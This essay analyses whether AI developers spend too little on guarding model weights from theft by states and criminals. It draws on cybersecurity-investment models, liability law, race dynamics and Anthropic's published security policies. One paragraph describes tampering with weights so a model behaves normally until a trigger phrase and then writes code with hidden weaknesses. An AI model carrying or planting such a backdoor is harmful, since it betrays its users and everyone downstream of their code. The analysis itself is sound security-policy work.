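If L is 2,000 (in millions of dollars), vαL is 100 and its square root is 10, so the company spends (10 − 1) ÷ 0.1 = $90 million. That spending lowers the chance of theft to 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%.

Now suppose the theft would cost society, including the company, $200 billion, because a thief could use the model to harm people who have never dealt with the company. With L at 200,000, the best amount to spend is $990 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 0.5%.

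| Spending | Chance of theft | Company's expected loss averted by the next dollar | Everyone's expected loss averted by the next dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | $100 | $10,000 |
| $90 million | 5% | $1 | $100 |
| $990 million | 0.5% | 1 cent | $1 |

Spending the extra $900 million would lower everyone's expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion, but it would save the company only $90 million, so shareholders could reasonably object. The fourth premise holds for this company, which has spent exactly as much as its own interest justifies. The fifth premise, that any protection still missing is worth little, is true for the company but badly wrong for everyone else.

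The $100 in the table doesn't depend on the invented values of v and α. On any smooth curve, the company stops spending when the next dollar would lower the chance of theft by 1/L, where L is the company's private loss from a theft. That dollar would avert expected social loss equal to the social loss from a theft divided by L, which here is $100.

The size of the shortfall depends on the curve. If S were v^(αz + 1), with the same v and α, the company would spend about $61 million and the best amount for everyone would be about $128 million, a shortfall of about $66 million instead of $900 million. Someone who knew only that the social loss was a hundred times the private loss could tell that the company spends too little, but not whether it needs to double its budget or multiply it by eleven.

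A donor can't simply collect the $100 either. If the donor paid for $10 million of the measures the company was already buying, the company would stop after spending $80 million of its own, and the total would still be $90 million.

In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended their model to include such outside losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that they add the losses of other organisations and individuals to the company's own, which makes the ceiling 37% of the expected social loss. The ceiling therefore rises by 37% of the expected loss to outsiders, and they take this increase as their estimate of how far a company might underinvest. The estimate can be far larger than the actual shortfall. In the example above, outsiders expect to lose $99 billion if the company does nothing, and 37% of that is about $36 billion, some forty times the $900 million by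 which the company falls short.

Gordon and Loeb also say they didn't design the original model for national assets or catastrophic losses. The model treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay more than $1 billion to remove that risk. The $990 million is therefore probably too low, if the rest of the example is right.

Companies can also spend too much on security. Suppose three companies have similar models and a thief needs only one of them. A company that improves its protection may just send the thief to a competitor. The company benefits but the world gains very little, so companies that compete to be the least attractive target can overspend. Lelarge studies the opposite situation, a network in which each protected computer makes infection less likely for all the others, and finds that the computers' owners spend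 too little. AI companies could be in either situation, depending on whether the thief wants a particular company's model and whether breaking into one company helps with breaking into the next.

### Protection that works only above a threshold

Gordon and Loeb assume that even a small sum buys a little protection. For example, a company that already has security staff can ask them to spend a few more hours on the problem. They warn that the 37% ceiling depends critically on the absence of fixed costs, and that a company facing a large enough fixed cost will spend nothing.

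Defence against states may well have large fixed costs. A state can use any route to the weights that is still open, so a company may have to pay for most of the defences before any of them helps much.

In another invented case, a programme costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of theft by a state from 30% to 5%, and no smaller version would be useful. A theft would cost the company $5 billion, so removing 25 percentage points of risk is worth $1.25 billion to it. That is less than half the programme's price, so the company rationally buys none of it. If the theft would cost society $100 billion, the programme is worth $25 billion to society, more than eight times its price.

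The only sensible comparison is between the whole programme and no programme, because extra spending prevents no harm to the company or anyone else until the programme is nearly complete. An analyst who looked only at small increases in spending would conclude that nobody should spend more, and would miss that the whole programme is worth $22 billion more than it costs.

The result depends heavily on how much the company itself would lose. The company would buy the programme unaided if a theft cost it more than $12 billion, because a quarter of that is $3 billion. Twelve billion dollars is about 1.2% of Anthropic's value before its share sale, which was close to $1 trillion. A supporter of the objection could well argue that the theft of a leading model would hurt the company at least that much. The best reply is probably that a government using the model in secret might cost the company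 few sales, even if other people lost a great deal.

A threshold also makes company behaviour sensitive to small changes in cost. If engineers could deliver the same protection for $1.2 billion, the company in this example would go from buying nothing to buying all of it.

### Attackers who keep trying

In the Gordon–Loeb model, spending makes an attack less likely to succeed but never discourages anyone from attacking. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, let the attacker respond. The company chooses its protection first. The attacker then makes as many attempts as are worth making, at a cost of c each, for a prize worth G. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is

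> 1 − (1 − s)^y

Once s falls to about c/G, the attacker gives up, because an attempt costs more than it is expected to bring in. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed for this the "Price of Deterrence". Spending that falls short of it can increase the number of attempts. Attackers make the most attempts against systems of intermediate strength, because very weak systems take few attempts to break and very strong ones aren't worth many.

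The company's best choice is then to pay the full Price of Deterrence, to accept some attacks but reduce their chance of success, or to spend nothing extra. Ebel and Mitra call these choices "all in", "some" and "none". In one of their examples, the company stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The company should pay for full deterrence if its initial vulnerability is below about 0.8, and spend nothing extra if it is higher. A threshold can therefore appear even without fixed costs.

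In their model, the company with the $2 billion loss can spend more on security than it saves. Suppose that a state values the weights at $10 billion and that each attempt costs it $10 million, RAND's figure for a standard operation by a leading state service. The 5% chance of theft now applies to each attempt. The state's best plan is to try about 77 times, which costs $770 million in total and gives it a 98% chance of success. If the company had spent nothing on security, that chance would have been 99.9%, so its $90 million reduced its expected losses by about $36 million.

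To deter this state, the company would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1%, which would cost about $5 billion on the same curve. A theft would cost the company only $2 billion, so its best choice is to spend nothing extra against this attacker. Society, with $200 billion at stake, should want the company to spend the $5 billion.

The calculation probably underestimates defence, because it assumes that a state could run 77 separate operations without the company noticing one and fixing the vulnerability, and that the state doesn't mind getting caught. It may also overestimate deterrence, because a government that badly wants a model may keep trying even when the expected return is negative. Still, it shows why a low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring when the attacker is patient.

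Ebel and Mitra find that the Gordon–Loeb model generally underestimates how much a company needs to spend for a prudent defence. A company that plans as though its attackers won't respond will therefore spend too little if it can afford full deterrence. If it can't, it may spend more than is in its own interest, on partial defences that a determined state will get past.

### Guessing at rare events

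To apply the stopping rule, a company has to know how likely a theft is, how much it would cost, and how much a given amount of spending would reduce that likelihood. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. According to Willemson, most information security decisions still rest on rules of thumb and experience.

A company can overestimate or underestimate these quantities, and the profit motive does little to correct either mistake. Suppose the company with the $90 million budget believes a theft would cost it $500 million, when the true figure is $2 billion. It will spend $40 million and face a 10% chance of theft. If it instead believes a theft would cost $8 billion, it will spend $190 million and face a 2.5% chance. Either mistake makes the sum of its spending and its true expected loss $50 million higher than necessary, so it has only a weak reason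 to find out which one it is making. For everyone together, expected losses are $15 billion higher with a 10% chance of theft than with a 2.5% chance.

Uncertainty makes some companies spend more on security. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company cares only about average results, but they note that a cautious company would spend more than their rule recommends, and that caution is the more realistic assumption when a loss could be very large. Executives who fear for their jobs may be even more cautious. This may lead the company to spend more than is best for its shareholders, but it brings its spending closer to what outsiders would want.

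On the other hand, security budgets are hard to defend, which pushes spending down. In the follow-up paper, Willemson asks how to measure a loss that never occurs. A security chief who prevents a theft has nothing to show for it, unlike a manager whose new product brings in revenue. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and security chiefs, but these conflicts could plausibly lead to underspending.

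Experience is an especially poor guide to rare events. A company with a 5% chance of theft each year has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. Managers who judge the risk by what they have seen will usually underestimate it and spend too little. After a well-known theft from a competitor, they may overspend for a while.

But a jump in security spending after an attack can be justified. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model so that every attack makes further attacks more likely for a time. This fits the evidence that attacks come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new software flaw. Protection also wears out as technology changes, so the company has to keep paying for it. In the paper's simulations, a company that adjusts its spending as attacks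 arrive does significantly better than one that fixes its budget in advance. Anthropic's rush to improve its security in spring 2026, when its new model had made it a more attractive target, looks like a sensible response of this kind.

A company can adjust in this way only if it knows when it is under attack, and Callegaro and colleagues assume that it does. If a state copies the weights unnoticed, the company will not increase its security spending when it should.

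## Harms from theft that the company does not bear

The objection's second premise is that the theft of a model would seriously harm its owner. Whether it would depends on who the thief is, what they do with the copy, and whether anyone finds out. Some thefts that would be terrible for other people would do the owner fairly little harm.

### What the owner loses

Since the company still has its weights after a theft, it can keep selling the model. It loses money only if the thief competes with it, or if customers, courts or governments react to the news.

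A thief who competes with the developer can do it real damage, though perhaps not for long. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of these "open-weight" models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. So about four months after a theft, customers who wanted a cheaper model of similar quality could probably have found one anyway. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month over the nine months in its prospectus. If a cheap copy took a fifth of that for four months, Anthropic would lose about $3 billion in revenue, and less in profit.

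A foreign army that runs the copy takes no customers, since it was never going to be a paying subscriber.

A theft that nobody discovers doesn't hurt the owner's reputation. Nobody can count undetected thefts, but a smaller incident shows how long an intrusion can last. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. The Next Web reported that a few outsiders started using it the same day, apparently by guessing its web address. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). They still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story and Anthropic said it was investigating.

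Those outsiders took no weights, and all their requests went through computers that Anthropic or its vendor could monitor. Someone who copies the weights can leave much less evidence. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, notes that states find dozens of unknown software flaws a year and that others take seven years on average to detect them. A model stolen through such a flaw would be long obsolete by then.

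The loss a company should plan for depends heavily on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose a theft would cost the company $8 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions if it became public, and nothing otherwise. If one theft in four becomes public, the company should expect to lose $2 billion per theft.

The company can also lower that figure by not investigating thoroughly. An alarm that detects a theft in progress is worth buying because it may save the weights, but an investigation into whether someone copied last year's model can't recover the copy and may give other people grounds to sue. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that fear of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks they create.

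Still, a theft that became public could be very expensive. An order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for a month would cost it about $3.7 billion in revenue, and the export restrictions of June 2026 show that the US government is willing to interrupt sales. Business customers might reasonably suspect that a thief who reached the weights could also reach the documents they had entrusted to the company. If a rival stole training methods as well, the damage would last longer than four months.

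The second premise therefore seems right for thefts that lead to a rival product or a scandal, but doubtful for thefts in which a state quietly copies the weights. A company doesn't know who will attack it, and many protections work against every kind of thief, so the measures it takes for fear of rivals and criminals also protect it somewhat against states. They protect it much less against the eight attack vectors that RAND considers feasible only for states.

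### What everyone else loses

A thief can run a stolen model without the company's filters and monitoring, and can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The model will then do almost anything it is capable of.

Theft is especially worrying when the model is good at finding weaknesses in software. Ramakrishnan quotes an announcement by Anthropic that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can use such a model to repair software, and thieves can use it to break in. The victims might be hospitals or banks that have never dealt with an AI company.

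In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years even if it goes well. Amodei was writing about open-weight models, but a stolen copy is just as hard to monitor or withdraw.

However, Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people far more thoroughly than they can now. A police state collects more messages and camera footage than its officers can review, but a capable model could review all of it. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that it can't train more powerful models than the United States. Stealing a finished model partly defeats that policy, because the thief needs chips to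 run the model but not to train it.

Aschenbrenner's essay is an early statement of a broader worry about losing a national lead. He expected AI companies to build models that could do AI research by themselves. A country that stole one could immediately use it to develop better models, even if its own research had been far behind. The leading country would then have little time to make its models safe, since pausing would mean falling behind. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. In his view, the theft of GPT-4 would hardly have mattered, but companies needed to start protecting their algorithmic secrets at once and preparing to protect the weights of later models.

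By Epoch AI's measure, the American lead over the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had already shrunk to months by 2026, so a theft would erase a smaller lead. But companies sometimes have better models than the ones they sell, and each month of a short lead may be more valuable than a month of a long one. Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that the leading companies would use their extra time for safety. They might instead use it to build still more capable models, in which case the world would lose less from a theft than he supposed.

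An attacker who can reach the weights may also be able to change them. For example, they could train the model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase, and then to write code with a hidden weakness. One altered file could affect everyone who uses the model. The company's interests are closer to other people's here than in a theft, because its own customers are the first victims and will leave if they find out. But customers who pass the flawed code on to others will spread the harm, and the company has no more reason to spend money preventing that than preventing the harm a thief does.

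### Why courts and insurers don't close the gap

If a company had to pay for all the harm from a theft, its loss would equal society's and it would want to buy the right amount of security. American courts could make companies pay for some of this harm. Ramakrishnan considers a case in which a developer protects a model poorly against its own staff, and an employee steals it and uses it to kill many people. The law on defective products doesn't apply, because the developer hadn't sold or distributed the model. But victims could still sue the developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

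Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when a criminal did the harm, but often not if the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and easy to foresee. In 2008, for instance, the Florida Supreme Court held that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief who might kill people with it.

The company may not have enough money to pay, though. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. They will therefore take too little care. In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

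> x + p(x) × ℓ

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, and ℓ is the harm. An injurer that has to pay for every accident, cares only about average results, and has assets y smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x) × y instead of x + p(x) × ℓ.

A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because the injurer pays nothing if it took the care that the court requires, which Shavell assumes is the amount that would be best for society. The invented company from the previous section spends $90 million on security if it counts only its own $2 billion loss, but the best amount for society is $990 million because a theft would do $200 billion of harm. The table shows what the company would spend if victims could always sue successfully.

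| Company's assets | Spending if it must pay after any theft | Spending if it must pay only when careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | $306 million | $306 million |
| $100 billion | $697 million | $990 million |
| $200 billion or more | $990 million | $990 million |

With $20 billion in assets, the company saves money by spending less on security than the court requires. Its best plan for doing so costs $622 million ($306 million in security and $316 million in expected payments), while satisfying the court would cost $990 million. With $100 billion in assets, the best such plan costs $1.4 billion, so the company takes the required care. On this curve, a company switches to the required care once its assets exceed a quarter of the harm, whatever the values of v and α.

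Anthropic, worth close to $1 trillion before its share sale, could on paper pay for $200 billion of harm. Its limited assets would matter only in a worse catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. If it has to pay regardless of how careful it was, it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. Much of an AI company's value is also profit that investors expect in future, which could disappear just when the victims made their claims.

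For smaller harms, proof is probably the greater difficulty. Victims of a cyberattack would have to learn that somebody had stolen a model, then show that the attacker had used it and that better security would have prevented the theft. Ramakrishnan notes that it is often hard to prove which open-weight model an attacker used, because no company has a record of the requests. The same is true of a stolen model running on the thief's computers. Courts sometimes make causation easier to prove when the defendant was clearly negligent, but that won't help victims who never learn of the theft.

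Suppose victims have a 1% chance of making the company with the $2 billion loss pay for their harm. Its expected loss from a theft then rises to about $4 billion, and it spends $131 million on security instead of $90 million, which is still far short of $990 million.

Some of the harm would never lead to a successful claim in an American court. People under surveillance in a police state are unlikely to know whose model their government is using. The loss of a national lead doesn't give anyone a clear injury to sue over. And if a state broke in even though the company's security was as good as its competitors', the company might well persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Shavell's result depends on the court requiring as much care as would be best for society. A court that required only ordinary industry practice would leave the company no financial reason to do more.

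Insurance has similar limits. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that bankruptcy would have spared them. Shavell shows that such people may rationally buy too little insurance or none. A government could make insurance compulsory, which would give the company a reason to take precautions if the insurer could check them and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full insurance would remove the company's financial reason to be careful.

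An insurer could check whether an AI company had installed a limit on outgoing data, but would have much more trouble finding out whether a foreign state had recruited one of the company's engineers.

Economists have qualified parts of Shavell's analysis. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that injurers who fear large losses may take more care even though they couldn't pay in full. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as security does, making injurers pay after any accident can produce more care than a negligence rule, the opposite of Shavell's ranking. Lawyers also disagree about the better rule for AI. A 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues for treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, which would make developers liable even if they had been careful. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness,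 but they would still have to connect the harm to the stolen model.

Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, which doesn't depend on the injurer's wealth or on victims winning in court. Regulation is less useful when the regulator can't work out what to require, and nobody has yet shown publicly which measures would stop a top-priority operation by a state.

### A model too dangerous to sell

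The gap between the company's loss and society's could be widest for a model that the company considers too dangerous to sell. Theft wouldn't reduce sales of the model, because there are none, and a thief would most want the same abilities that led the company not to sell it.

Suppose the invented company would lose only $100 million from the theft of such a model, mostly through embarrassment, while the harm to society would still be $200 billion. The company would spend about $12 million protecting the model and accept a 22% chance of theft. The best amount for society would still be $990 million. Keeping the model off the market would protect the public from dangerous customers, but it would also remove most of the company's commercial reason to guard the weights.

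METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end misuse by its customers by taking a model offline, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the company has the weights. METR therefore recommends securing the weights before developing more powerful models, rather than waiting until just before a public release.

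Claude Mythos Preview came close to this case. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defending against cyberattacks. But the company was already planning to make money from similar models. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale one day. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

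A theft in April could therefore have reduced Anthropic's sales in June. Anthropic also didn't neglect security while the model was off the market, since its big security effort began that April. So the example shows that a company can protect a model that earns little at the time, but not whether Anthropic did so for its future sales, its reputation or the public.

An unsold model can also be valuable for internal research. If it helps the company's engineers finish the next model a month early, it may be worth billions of dollars. But the engineers can still use the model after it is stolen, so the company loses only the part of that value that comes from no one else having the model.

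How much of the harm the owner bears depends on the thief. A competitor that stole a model capable of AI research might catch up within months, and the owner could lose more than it would from the theft of a model that only answers customers' questions. If an intelligence service used the stolen model only for spying, the owner would keep its research lead over commercial rivals. A state might also pass the model on to its own AI companies, as Aschenbrenner feared. The owner would then have a strong commercial reason to prevent the theft, but the harm to everyone else would also be larger. Using the unsold model for internal research therefore makes it better protected than the $12 million example suggests, but the company's interest still does not match everyone else's.

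### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

Anyone may soon be able to download an open-weight model as capable as the one a thief would have stolen. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested for hacking ability, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. If criminals will be able to download an equally dangerous model in six months, a theft today adds only the extra harm done in those six months.

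This is a good reason to lower estimates of the social loss from stealing an ordinary model, but six months can matter a lot in computer security. If defenders have a powerful model first, they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic's programme for its partners was meant to give defenders this head start, which they lose if a thief copies the model at the outset. A state could also steal each new model in turn and never have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

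The measured gap may also understate the time a theft would save. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the best models were at the runner-up's current level from how long the runner-up will take to reach the best models' current level. AISI measured how long ago. It found GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly equal to Claude models from February 2026 and November 2025. Those Claude models came out before Mythos Preview, which AISI counts among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

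The gap also may not keep shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, although it used a different test from AISI's. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, so the gap might widen if American companies managed to prevent distillation.

Good open-weight models also reduce the owner's loss from theft, because customers who can soon get a similar model for free have less reason to buy a stolen one. So even if open-weight models reduce the social loss, the gap between it and the owner's loss may not narrow.

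Another objection is that easy theft might make countries less eager to race. Suppose leading in AI is worth W to a country, trailing is worth B, and the loser of the race has a chance s of stealing the winner's model and catching up. The reward for winning then falls from W − B to (1 − s) × (W − B), so a 50% chance of theft halves it. Better security would increase the reward, which might encourage both countries to take more risks to win.

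The reasoning is sound but leaves out how the leader might react. A country that expects to lose its lead may hurry to use it, or skip safety work to stay a few months ahead. Companies also race for customers, and a foreign army that steals a model doesn't take those customers. Theft also gives more groups a dangerous model, including some that may have been unable to build one. There seems to be no good estimate of how these effects compare. The objection is a reason to be less confident that better security makes the world safer, but not a reason to think that companies already take the harm to others into account.

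Some companies may count this harm for other reasons. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public benefit, and a company that cares about the victims of a theft will spend more than its own losses justify. This makes a difference even if the company cares less about them than about itself. If the company with the $2 billion loss counted each dollar of harm to others as ten cents of its own losses, it would spend about $320 million on security instead of $90 million, and the chance of theft would fall from 5% to 1.5%.

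Anthropic's delays to training suggest that it acts on its concern for others, although outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives that concern. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be equally unwise to treat AI companies as driven only by narrow self-interest and to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. To the extent that companies protect the public out of concern for it, the objection is closer to right about how much security they buy, even though it is wrong to credit commercial incentives.

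However, a public-benefit duty applies only to the company that has it. If a rival with an equally dangerous model considers only its own losses when deciding how much to spend on security, a state can steal the rival's model instead.

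## What strict security costs a company in a race

The earlier examples priced security in dollars, and the leading AI companies have plenty of money. Strict security also slows research, which can hurt a company far more than spending on staff and equipment when competitors are close behind. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), considers this slowdown the main drawback of strict security.

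### How security slows research

Controls that Anthropic (2026) first published as plans in October 2024 illustrate how strict security can slow everyday work. An employee who needs the model weights has to give a reason, get another employee's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and the access is temporary. Each request may take only minutes, but a team may make many a week. Anthropic also planned several clearance levels so that fewer employees would know its training techniques, which would leave fewer people able to suggest solutions to training problems.

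An isolated network is much harder to work on. Somebody has to inspect each new software library and bring it in before researchers can use it. Somebody also has to check results on the way out, since a large file of measurements could hide part of the weights. This would slow safety researchers as much as anyone, because much of their work is testing the newest model in as many ways as they can think of. Slower safety research would hurt the public as well as the company.

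Strict security may also drive researchers to leave. Brundage notes that employees get annoyed when a company asks them to use a company phone, let alone to leave their electronics outside the office. A researcher who joins a competitor takes along whatever secrets they remember, so strict rules can themselves cause leaks.

The larger a company's lead, the more it can slow down without being overtaken. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its competitor, and each takes 12 months to build a model. The company then adopts strict security and the competitor doesn't.

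| Research speed lost | Time to build the next model | Position afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 months | 3 months ahead |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 1.7 months ahead |
| 20% | 15 months | Level |
| 50% | 24 months | 9 months behind |

A 10% slowdown adds about six weeks to the time this company takes to build each model, roughly as long as Anthropic's one-time delay to pre-training in late 2026. These delays would accumulate, and the company would lose its lead while building its third model.

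### Brundage's case for guarding the weights anyway

Brundage half-jokingly calls someone a "security doomer" if they think that companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees with much of this. He writes that a company couldn't accept a 50% slowdown, or measures so irritating that all its researchers left. Most measures would slow or irritate researchers far less than that, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive. Companies therefore gradually add as many as they think they can tolerate, and he expected that this would not be enough to stop sophisticated states.

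Some traditional security measures may hurt an AI company more than they help it. A weapons laboratory can require a security clearance for everyone, but the leading American AI companies depend on many people who aren't citizens and generally can't get one. If those people had to leave, the company would lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

Even so, Brundage thinks companies can protect their weights without giving up too much. Almost nobody needs a copy of them. Even the company's own researchers mostly need to send the model questions or train it further, and they can do both through software that doesn't give them access to the weights. Because the weights file is huge, a company can also make it harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its systems.

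A hypothetical example shows why such a limit need not slow anybody down. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A data centre that sends out ten million answers a day, each about 300 words long, sends roughly 20 gigabytes of text daily. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of this traffic would need about 27 years to copy the model. However, a very popular service sends out far more text, and a thief might use several data centres at once, so the experts who doubted such limits in RAND's interviews may be right about the busiest models.

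In Brundage's picture of success, nobody can move weights out of a data centre unless several people agree, only approved kinds of messages pass through its cables, and well-funded testers repeatedly try to break in. He wants this only for the models that need it most, and he thinks companies and governments can reduce the cost by sharing research. If one company works out how to let its staff retrain a model without being able to copy it, and publishes the design, the others can skip most of the trial and error.

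Others who want state-proof security also treat productivity as part of the problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that reaching SL5 without losing productivity needs "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, data-centre operators and governments. It also says that, by default, SL5 is unlikely to arrive before AI can automate AI research.

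Brundage doesn't establish how large the slowdown would be. His 50% figure is only an illustration, and he admits that nobody will know how far the burden of good weight security can be reduced until companies try it. A company might well adopt it alone if it slowed research by 2%, but at 20% the company would probably wait for its competitors to do the same.

### Why each company waits for the others

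In another invented case, companies A and B have equally good models and will earn $20 billion in profit between them.

- If both work at the same speed, they split the profit equally. If only one adopts strict security, it falls behind and loses $4 billion of its share to the other.
- Strict security also costs $1 billion in staff and equipment.
- A company with ordinary security expects to lose $2 billion to theft. One with strict security expects to lose nothing.
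- Outsiders expect to lose $50 billion if either company has ordinary security, because a state can steal whichever model is easier to reach. If both are strict, outsiders expect to lose $5 billion.

The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| | B chooses strict security | B chooses ordinary security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A chooses strict security** | A earns 9, B earns 9, outsiders lose 5 | A earns 5, B earns 12, outsiders lose 50 |
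| **A chooses ordinary security** | A earns 12, B earns 5, outsiders lose 50 | A earns 8, B earns 8, outsiders lose 50 |

If B is strict, A earns $12 billion with ordinary security and $9 billion with strict security. If B has ordinary security, A earns $8 billion by doing the same and $5 billion by being strict. Each company is therefore better off with ordinary security whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with $8 billion, although each would earn $9 billion if both were strict.

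A company in this position goes strict by itself only if

> loss from theft avoided > cost of staff and equipment + profit lost by being slower

Here the left side is $2 billion and the right side is $5 billion. If A adopted strict security anyway, it would give up $3 billion and outsiders would be no safer, because the state would steal B's model.

A's choice changes if it counts each dollar outsiders lose as ten cents of its own. A will then match B's level of security. If B is strict, strict security is worth $8.5 billion to A and ordinary security is worth $7 billion. If B has ordinary security, strict security is worth nothing to A and ordinary security is worth $3 billion.

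### What Anthropic will promise alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, looks a lot like the policy of a company in A's position. When it released version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards, known as ASL-3, by itself and at a reasonable cost, but that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

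Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic recommends it for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. The company says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

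It does make some conditional promises:

- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can.
- If it is clearly the only company about to have such a model, it will hold itself to the same standard, and delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
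- If a competitor introduces a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A would choose the promise to match competitors if it counted outsiders' losses at a tenth of their value. The promise to wait while in the lead also makes sense, because a company far ahead loses little by slowing down.

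In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise strong precautions, which it could lower if competitors didn't keep up. It now promises weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They agree that the collective action problem is real. They argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

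A company that wants to avoid an expensive precaution has a reason to say that nobody could take it alone, so the policy is better evidence of what Anthropic will promise than of what SL4 would cost. The policy also doesn't fully predict what Anthropic will do, since the company reserves the right to pause in other circumstances and delayed its next model without announcing any such agreement with competitors.

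### Anthropic's attempt to measure the slowdown

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. It says it made the goals public partly because safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In other words, Anthropic wants outside pressure to help it finish work that it might otherwise set aside for commercial reasons.

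Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap, includes a February plan to start "moonshot" projects on extreme security. Candidates included vetting staff continuously and having everyone, including researchers, use the models without direct access to the weights. In April the company chose two projects. One was a small prototype of its daily work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strong physical protection. It was meant partly to find out the "productivity impact", the number missing from Brundage's argument. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, so the company would notice if an attacker had altered the model.

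The first phase of the security prototype, a list of the necessary components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September and moved the staff and other resources to a broader programme of fixing many smaller weaknesses, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

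Fixing smaller weaknesses before building defences against states seems reasonable, since attackers look for the weakest point and the smaller fixes help against every kind of attacker. But a growing company will always have smaller weaknesses to fix, so the same reasoning could justify postponing those defences indefinitely.

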